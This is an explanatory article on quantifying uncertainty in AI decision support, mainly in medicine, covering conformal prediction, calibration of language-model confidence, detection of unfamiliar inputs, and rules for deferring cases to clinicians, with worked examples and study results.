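Some systems give a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. Conformal prediction is a way of building such lists so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, contain the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works like this:

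1. The developer sets aside 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. The general rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by the target and round up, and here 100 × 0.9 = 90.
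4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with chest pain, the model might give pneumonia 55%, a clot 30%, heart failure 10% and everything else 5%. The list would contain pneumonia and a clot, so the physician would know that the software had ruled out neither.

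The method works because the new case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 results, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the cutoff. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be long.

However, the guarantee is an average over patients. If nine patients in ten have a common condition, the software could reach 90% overall by including the right answer for 95% of them and only 45% of the rest. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this simple version tends to fall short in difficult subgroups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can promise the same coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so with only 99 calibration cases, the true coverage at one site could easily be anywhere from about 83% to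 95%.

A short list can also be misleading. Suppose an infection classifier processes 1,000 records and, as promised, 900 of its lists contain the right label. If 500 lists include both "infection" and "no infection", those lists can't be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 500 records with a single label. A nurse who trusted those single labels would be wrong one time in five. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) advises against using the method to select which cases to automate, and sees limited practical value in it when there are few classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists with labels from several experts, and found that the lists reliably included the true class but were often lengthened by unlikely ones.

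The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four versions of the method to pancreatic cancer samples from a new cohort. The target was 95% coverage, but coverage reached about 85% at best, even with a correction for the difference between cohorts. By comparison, coverage in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* was 94.2% for the same target.

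The lists may still be useful after such a shift. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a model misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from another source, and the conformal version marked 112 of those as uncertain. But a hospital can't assume that a developer's 90% will hold for its own patients. It can check by counting how often the lists contain the right answer for them, and the developer can recalculate the cutoff from local cases.

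### Confidence from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text and do not normally show a probability for each possible diagnosis. Instead, an operator can ask the model to state its confidence, ask it the same question several times, or ask a different model.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, asking them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, at 0.06, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. By specialty, the average ECE ranged from 0.041 for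 skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Each model answered only 100 questions per specialty, so chance may explain some of the differences between specialties.

A model that is 70% confident and right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, even though it is underconfident. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't support Boie and colleagues' interpretation that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong.

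Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to other tasks. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases with images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 49% correctly on the first attempt, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, stated certainty had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.124 at most). One model, Grok, rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and a score that hardly varies can't help an operator tell right answers from wrong ones.

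Han and colleagues also asked each question 20 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then calculated a combined score by multiplying each answer's share of the 20 responses by its average stated confidence. An answer given 12 times with an average confidence of 80% would score 48%. The table shows each method's AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

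| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement was much more informative than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro, but not for the other models. The combined score looks best overall, although the researchers devised it after seeing the data and still need to test it on other cases. With 94 cases, most of the differences within a row are too small to be certain. Repetition is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case to produce 20 answers, though about 10 seemed to be enough.

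Other medical studies differ on which signal is better. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested small models on questions about medical images, found that agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence. No wording of the request consistently improved calibration. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) found that stated confidence was more dependable than agreement across datasets. That study examined whether confidence rose with accuracy as a model received more information about the patient, which is a different question from whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

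Some developers also use the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that this probability was better calibrated than stated confidence on 2,487 US medical exam questions, but the difference was small for GPT-4o. Operators usually can't see these probabilities, and *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that they become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback.

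A model can also repeat a mistake. Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 70 of their cases correctly at the first attempt and 68 when they took the most common of 20 answers. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, even the best models repeated their answers far more often than their low accuracy justified. Repetition is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though a change in the answer between attempts is a good reason to check it.

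A different model may not make the same mistake. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on a diagnosis, they were right 77.6% of the time on one dataset and 91.3% on another that combined several types of input. Both models are now old, and on the first dataset more than one in five shared diagnoses were wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On a test of general knowledge, this predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models, but the paper does not show that the result holds for clinical cases.

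Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so a hospital should retest any confidence signal on its own questions with the version it uses. Asking the model again, or asking a second model, adds no information about the patient. If two models read the same incomplete chart and both suggest pneumonia, a physician with good reason to suspect a clot still needs a scan.

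## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier's confidence score is calculated as if one of its labels must be correct, so the score can be high even when none of them is. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) gave photographs of faces to a network that sorts skin images into seven types of lesion. The network labelled every face a vascular lesion, an abnormality of the blood vessels.

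Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. A disease missing from the training data is more dangerous than an input that gets an obviously wrong label, which no physician would act on, because the scan looks like the kind the software normally handles. Some systems look for unfamiliar inputs and flag the output to warn the operator that the system may have no basis for its answer.

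### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

A network with a fixed list of classes estimates the probability of each class on the condition that the input belongs to one of them, as *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) sets out formally. It does not estimate whether the condition holds. It computes a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>* for each class *k* and turns the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

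$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities add up to 100% for any input. Suppose a classifier is trained only to recognize pneumonia, a clot and heart failure. A typical case of pneumonia gets raw scores of 8, 4 and 3 for the three classes, in that order, and a disease absent from the training data gets 1, −3 and −4. The new disease matches every class far less well, but softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, which are the same in both cases. The classifier therefore gives pneumonia a probability of 97.6% both times.

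A network's confidence can even rise as inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about inputs very far from that data. As inputs move farther away, the raw scores eventually change at constant rates, so the gaps between them keep growing and the top probability approaches 100%. Developers can prevent this by adding a "none of these" class whose score overtakes the others far from the training data, as proposed in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). But that guarantee covers only distant inputs, so it may not apply to an unknown lung disease that looks very much like pneumonia.

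### New classes, changed settings and corrupted inputs

An input can be unfamiliar because its true label is new to the system, because it comes from a new setting, or because it is damaged.

| | Physician | Fire manager or dispatcher | Infection-control nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | A lung disease that emerged after the developer collected the scans | Steam from a new power plant, when the system knows only smoke, dust and cloud | A type of infection that has no label in the training records |
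| Changed setting | A scan from another manufacturer's machine | A fire in a fuel type that the spread model has never seen, such as a eucalyptus plantation | Notes from a newly acquired hospital that uses different abbreviations |
| Corrupted input | An ultrasound image with a ruler or text across it | A blurred image from a camera with a dirty lens | Temperatures in Fahrenheit in a field meant for Celsius |

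Research on other systems describes some of these problems. *DIsoN* (2025) tests detectors on medical images marked with rulers and text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list camera blur and mixed-up temperature units among the faults that can disrupt an autonomous vehicle or robot.

Inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where new classes appear, or covariate shift, where the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning. Most changed settings and corrupted inputs are covariate shift, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it. *COOkeD* (2025) argues that it should not, because a good classifier ought to recognise a known class under different lighting or in a different style. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that medical training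 data are often scarce, so a classifier may not cope with another scanner and a warning may be more useful than trying to make it cope. A hospital needs that warning if it has tested its software only on the old scanner, but can do without it if it has tested both. Buyers should ask which of these shifts a vendor's flag responds to.

### Detectors that use the classifier's own scores

Every detector computes a number for each input and flags the input when the number crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest class probability and flags the input if that probability is below, say, 70%. It needs only the classifier's ordinary output, so a developer can add it to almost any system. It fails when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that such a threshold helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

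Gutbrod and colleagues describe a network that names surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar video and 94% in video of robotic kidney operations on pigs, which used different instruments. A detector that flagged low confidence would therefore have flagged the grasper labels in the familiar video first.

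The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall size:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}$$

*T* is a setting that developers often leave at 1. Low energy means that at least one class matches strongly. The pneumonia case above has an energy of −8.0 and the unknown disease −1.0, so a threshold of −4 would separate them even though their class probabilities are identical. The method needs the raw scores, which a vendor may not provide, and it fails when an unfamiliar input happens to produce a large raw score. In Park and colleagues' tests, with a threshold that passed 95% of familiar skin images, the energy score flagged none of the faces.

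### Detectors that measure distance from the training data

Before a network computes its raw scores, it turns each input into a long list of numbers called features. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new input lies from the training cases. The Mahalanobis method works as follows:

1. The developer runs the training cases through the network and records their features.
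2. For each class *c*, the developer calculates the average features, *μ<sub>c</sub>*, and then a matrix *Σ* that describes how much the features normally vary around these averages, alone and together.
3. For a new input with features *f*, the software calculates the squared distance to every class and keeps the smallest:

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

4. The software flags the input if *M* exceeds the threshold.

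The matrix makes unusual differences count for more. For a feature that varies independently of the others, a difference of 4 adds 1 to the total if the feature's standard deviation is 4, but adds 16 if the standard deviation is 1.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new input to, for example, the tenth-closest training case, rather than to an average. It suits classes that form several separate clusters, which an average would combine, but the software has to store features for individual training cases.

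Both methods need access to the inside of the network, and both fail when the features leave out whatever makes the input unusual. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that novelty detection succeeds only if new objects end up with different features from known ones. Gutbrod and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell smoky frames of gallbladder surgery from clear ones, and the nearest-neighbour detector did worse than guessing. The smoke often lay away from the instruments, so training the network to recognise instruments would have done little to make its features represent smoke.

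### Ensembles and models of the data itself

An ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains on the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree on familiar cases, because the training data pushed them towards the same answers. On unfamiliar cases, nothing has forced them to agree. With *M* networks, where *p<sub>m</sub>* is one network's set of class probabilities and *p̄* is the average set, a common measure of disagreement is

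$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy, *H*, is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Suppose one network assigns pneumonia a probability of 90% and another assigns it 10%, with a clot as the only alternative. Their average is 50% and *D* is 0.37. If both networks rate pneumonia and a clot as equally likely, the average is still 50%, but *D* is zero because their probabilities are the same. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. It fails when every network makes the same mistake, which is quite possible when they were all trained on the same cases.

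Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most of these methods are flawed in principle because they don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar case that is ambiguous, and a familiar input can have an unusual position in feature space. They argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't fix this mismatch, so some errors will remain however well a developer tunes the detector. A detector may still be useful, but its flag is indirect evidence that an input is unlike the training data.

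Other methods model the inputs directly and don't need a classifier. A reconstruction detector learns to compress familiar images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Its score is the difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x̂*, usually the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Training the detector requires familiar images but not their diagnoses. It fails when it rebuilds unfamiliar images just as well, or when the abnormality is so small that it adds almost nothing to the total error.

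A density model estimates how probable each input would be among the training data and flags the improbable ones. Its estimate may depend heavily on simple properties such as smoothness, so it can give a plain image of something absent from the training data a higher probability than a detailed image of something the data includes. Li and colleagues conclude that density and generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

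### How well detectors work on medical images

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. They also separate inputs that differ subtly from the training data, called near-OOD (out-of-distribution), from those that differ obviously, called far-OOD.

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, arranged around three classifiers:

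- The first looked for dividing cells in tumour tissue. The subtle cases were mainly other cancers, some from dogs, and the obvious ones were cells prepared with different stains for other medical purposes.
- The second named instruments in gallbladder surgery. The subtle cases came from operations with different instruments, and the obvious ones showed bowel polyps and eye surgery.
- The third separated Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain scans. The subtle cases were brains with strokes or tumours, and brain scans of another type (CT). The obvious ones were scans of hearts and abdomens.

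The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors described above and for ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how far an input's features deviate in directions where the training data hardly vary.

| Detector | Tumour cells: subtle | Tumour cells: obvious | Surgery: subtle | Surgery: obvious | Brain: subtle | Brain: obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
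| Energy | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The distance detectors were generally better than those based on class scores, which performed close to chance on the subtle cases. The order tends to reverse on everyday photographs, so a hospital can learn little from a vendor's results on such photographs. In the surgical tests, every detector in the table did worse on bowel polyps and eye surgery than on other operations with similar instruments, even though a surgeon would easily see that the first two were different. Three detectors scored well below 0.5, meaning that they rated the wrong procedure as more familiar than the right one.

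One detector did much better than the rest, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on subtle cases. It measures Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to colours and edges. But Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading. Its layer weights were set using examples of unfamiliar images, which nobody has for a disease that has yet to appear. It also relied heavily on differences between scanners and stains. Its performance fell sharply when the tumour images came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in the type of cell. The high scores on brain scans may have a similar cause, since the stroke and tumour scans came from other collections.

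A fairer way to test a detector on unknown diseases is to leave a known disease out of training and check whether the detector flags it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) builds its subtle cases this way. A hospital can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can ask the vendor to run this test.

Park and colleagues' older results show how much a missed subtle case can matter. Their Mahalanobis detector, set to pass 95% of familiar inputs, caught 98% of everyday sounds fed to a lung-sound classifier. It caught only 46% of lung sounds recorded with a different stethoscope, on which the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 78.5% to 2.1%. More recent detectors still have difficulty with ordinary photographs. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on a difficult combination of known objects that looked unusual and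 new objects that looked normal. Existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69, and the best version of the paper's method reached 0.80.

### What the flags look like to an operator

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one. On the face photographs, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.80 but flagged none at the threshold Park and colleagues used. A more practical figure is the false-flag rate at 95% detection, the share of familiar inputs that the system flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

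In this invented example, a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The developer offers two thresholds.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs flagged | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 1,980 of 9,900 (20%) | 198 of 9,900 (2%) |
| Total flags | 2,075 | 258 |
| Share of flags that are true | 5% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 5 | 40 |

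With the sensitive threshold, an operator has to check 2,075 cases to find 95 unfamiliar inputs, and may well stop taking the flags seriously. As with infection alerts, the low base rate makes most of these flags false. The strict threshold cuts the work by almost nine-tenths but misses 40 unfamiliar inputs. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many flags the staff can check.

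This choice can be hard to see in published figures because researchers use the abbreviation FPR95 in two ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when 95% of familiar inputs pass. Other researchers use it for the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. With 100 unfamiliar and 9,900 familiar inputs, an FPR95 of 20% means 80 unfamiliar inputs caught and 495 false flags under the first definition, but 95 caught and 1,980 false flags under the second. Buyers should ask for the share of unfamiliar inputs missed and the share of familiar inputs flagged separately.

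A site can confidently measure only the detector's false-flag rate, not its miss rate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that familiar data are enough to set a tolerable false-flag rate, but that balancing false flags against misses would require examples of unfamiliar inputs. A fire agency could run the detector on last summer's ordinary images and choose the threshold that flags 2% of them, but it still would not know how many unfamiliar images the detector would miss.

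### Why an output without a flag can still be wrong

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags images that differ from the training data, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. Park and colleagues' skin classifier was right on 92% of familiar images and on 74% of images from a related but different collection. If 100 of 10,000 images came from the other collection, the classifier would make about 26 errors on those and about 792 on the familiar ones. A perfect detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar images, including about 74 that the classifier had labelled correctly. It would catch only about 3% of the errors. The actual detector, which used Mahalanobis distance, flagged about 10% of the unfamiliar images.

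Hodge and colleagues explain the sources of the remaining errors using the example of a system that reads traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. The system is not meant to read Chinese signs. It is meant to read rare European signs, but the training images may include too few of them. The system may also fail to learn a sign that the training images do include, because of how the developer trained it. A detector that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to flag that last sign. Similarly, a dispatcher's camera system might be trained on many images of smoke at dusk and still recognise it poorly.

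A flag that an input is unlike the training data is a reason to doubt the output, but the lack of a flag adds little to what the operator already knows from local validation.

### Guaranteed detection rates for unknown classes

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general when they overlap with familiar ones. If a new disease sometimes produces exactly the same scan as pneumonia, no detector that uses only the scan can distinguish the two diseases in those cases.

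Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that a weaker promise is possible, such as catching at least 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. Their method needs a clean set of familiar cases and a mixed set that also contains unknown classes, without labels to show which cases those are. It also needs the share of unknowns in the mixed set, *α*. For any threshold, let *F*<sub>0</sub> be the share of clean cases that score below it, *F<sub>m</sub>* the share of mixed cases and *F<sub>a</sub>* the share of unknowns. Then

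$$F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a mixed set of 1,000 records contains 100 unknowns and 900 familiar records, and 725 records score below a threshold. In the clean set, 80% of records score below it, so about 720 of the 900 familiar records should too. The other 5 must be unknowns. The threshold therefore flags 95 of the 100 unknowns, although nobody has identified any of them. The method chooses the highest threshold that meets the target, to keep false flags down.

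The subtraction is fragile. If chance moved 10 more records below the threshold, the estimated number of missed unknowns would triple from 5 to 15. The number of records needed in each set, *n*, is therefore large:

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2}$$

Here *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and *ε* is a margin added to the target miss rate. If both are 5%, the formula requires about 315,000 records per set when 10% of the mixed set is unknown, and about 35 million when 1% is unknown.

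These requirements are stricter than necessary in practice. In simulations with a target detection rate of 98%, Liu and colleagues' method caught 97.5% of unknowns with 10,000 records per set and 10% unknowns, but only 71% with 100 records and 1% unknowns. A high detection rate can also bring many false flags. On six standard datasets, with a target detection rate of 95%, the method flagged between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar cases, depending largely on how well the underlying detector separated them from the unknowns.

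A site that does not know *α* can use an upper limit, but in some tests, overstating *α* by one percentage point or less raised the false-flag rate by as much as 34 points. A more serious restriction is that future unknowns must resemble those in the mixed set. A hospital could use the method for rare diseases that are already in its records but unrecognised. The guarantee would not cover a disease that first appears next year, or inputs designed to deceive the system.

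Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, extend the idea behind conformal prediction to provide a different guarantee. Their method limits the expected share of flags that are false, for example to 10%, without assuming a particular distribution for the data. That would protect an operator from thousands of useless flags. It does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the system will catch, and even a detector that flagged nothing would meet the limit.

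### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

The developer of a skin classifier can list its seven classes and count its training images, but language models have no such list, and their training text covers almost every subject. The National Academies observe that it is hard to say what the training data cover even for ordinary image classifiers, and harder for models trained on much of the internet. *OODBench* (2026) similarly concludes that the training data for models that combine images and text are too broad for researchers to define an unfamiliar input as one from a category missing from the data.

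Often nobody outside the company that trained a model can check its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then adding mistakes to the input, which the model can't have seen in training. This gives a clean experiment, but a hospital can't do the same with a commercial model.

A language model is first trained on a vast amount of general text, and developers then fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines unfamiliarity separately for each stage. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to find infections in adult records, and a nurse gives it the record of a newborn. The general text probably covered infections in newborns, but the fine-tuning examples included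 no newborn records.

One detector compares the stages directly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that uses the probability each version of the model gives to the text *x*:

$$R(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning makes text like the hospital's adult records more probable, so *R* is high for those records. It should be lower for the newborn's record, and the software flags low values. The method requires both versions of the model and the probabilities they assign. A hospital that buys access to a finished product may not have these.

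A site can instead compare each new input with the cases it used to validate the system. If the nurse's hospital tested its model on adults from three wards, it can use simple rules to flag any record from a child or another ward. A fire agency can do the same for cameras, months and fuel types that its trial left out. Such rules won't detect an unknown disease in an adult on a tested ward, but they work with any model and don't require access to its training data.

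## Deciding what happens to a flagged or uncertain case

If a rule flags the newborn's record because the hospital tested its model only on adults, the nurse still has to classify the record. The hospital should decide beforehand how to handle such cases, because staff who improvise will each handle them differently. It has five main options.

| Response | What favours it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
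| Withhold the output | A wrong output could do serious harm, and the operator can judge the case without help | The operator may take the missing output as a sign that nothing is wrong |
| Show it with a warning | Time is short, and the output is still better than no information | The operator may follow it anyway |
| Request better input | The fault lies in the input, and a repeat is quick and safe | Delay, and sometimes another scan for the patient |
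| Send the case to a second reader | An error would be costly, and a qualified colleague is free | The colleague has less time for other cases |
| Use the procedure from before the AI system | The system is unreliable for a whole group of cases | It needs enough staff who still know the procedure |

A fire dispatcher with a blurred image of a ridge can point a second camera at it within seconds. If no other camera covers the ridge and there are houses nearby, he needs the AI system's output immediately, along with its warning. An infection-control nurse usually has days, so she can read the whole chart or ask a colleague. If a physician on a night shift has no second reader, the hospital's rule should specify which diagnosis to treat as real until one arrives.

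In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), an interview study in cardiac care, clinicians said they could read some images that the software would reject. A clinician should therefore look at a rejected scan before sending the patient for another.

### Answering only above a confidence cutoff

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff and leaves the other cases to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1970. The share of cases that the system answers is its coverage. A higher cutoff reduces coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, also reduces the error rate among the answers. The numbers in this example are invented:

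| Confidence cutoff | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases left to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

With a cutoff of 80%, the clinician receives 200 cases, of which the model got 60 (30%) wrong. Raising the cutoff to 95% adds 300 cases, of which the model got only 30 (10%) wrong. The higher cutoff therefore makes sense only if the clinician would get fewer than 10% of those 300 cases wrong.

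In practice, a system may have to leave many cases to people to perform better on the rest. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) used software that looks for additional illnesses in patients' records, and tested ways of deciding which patients to leave to a person. The software's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 0.70 when it handled every patient. To raise the score to 0.82 on the patients the software kept, the two better methods had to hand over 49% and 54% of all patients.

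### Handing over cases that a person is likelier to get right

A confidence cutoff ignores how well the clinician would do. A model may be only 60% sure about a scan that clinicians misread half the time, and handing over that scan would make an error more likely. Learning to defer compares the two. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, the best rule for minimising errors is to hand over input *x* when

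$$P(\text{clinician is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{y} P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer *y*, which is the chance that an ideal model would be right. To estimate the left-hand side, developers need clinicians' own answers to many cases with known outcomes.

An early medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers mainly from Google described in a preprint and then in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. The preprint, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, explains how it works:

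1. The developer collects cases with the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the model does better. It smooths these estimates, because few cases share exactly the same score.
3. The developer chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, which determines the range of scores that go to a clinician.
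4. If a new case falls within that range, a clinician reads it without AI. Otherwise the model's answer stands.

CoDoC needs only the scores, so a hospital could add it to a product whose inner workings it can't see or change.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram there, with a third opinion if necessary.

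| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Compared with double reading alone, the first CoDoC setting would have found about 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. The second setting improved both figures slightly and reduced the average number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

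They also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using images from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not improve the two most accurate. Even when they trained CoDoC on the test cases, it could hardly improve those two. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

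All these workflows were simulated. The researchers combined the model's answers with readings that clinicians had already made, so no clinician knew that software had flagged a case as difficult.

### What later studies found

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI system alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Software that assigned each case to either the AI system or an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, no better than the AI system alone. When the software could also assign cases to a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

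That figure comes from a small dataset, and the researchers pooled the radiologists' readings into one hypothetical reader. The software did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Most of the gain may come from knowing whether the AI or the radiologist is better at each finding, which a hospital could record in a written list. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) found a similar split in liver scarring, with radiologists better at recognising cirrhosis and the model better at recognising early disease. Dividing the cases accordingly cut the number of assessments radiologists made by 74% to 92%.

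Learned deferral can also hand over the wrong cases. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned-deferral methods with five that use an uncertainty cutoff, on 101,442 eye images from screening for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. One learned method handed over mainly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. On images with added noise, it tended to hand over cases the model had classified correctly and keep those it had misclassified. Most of the cutoff methods performed better. But on images from a camera missing from the training data, no model classified well enough for the researchers to test deferral. A site with a new camera should therefore return to its earlier procedure until it has tested the system on the new images.

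### When deferral reduces errors and when it adds them

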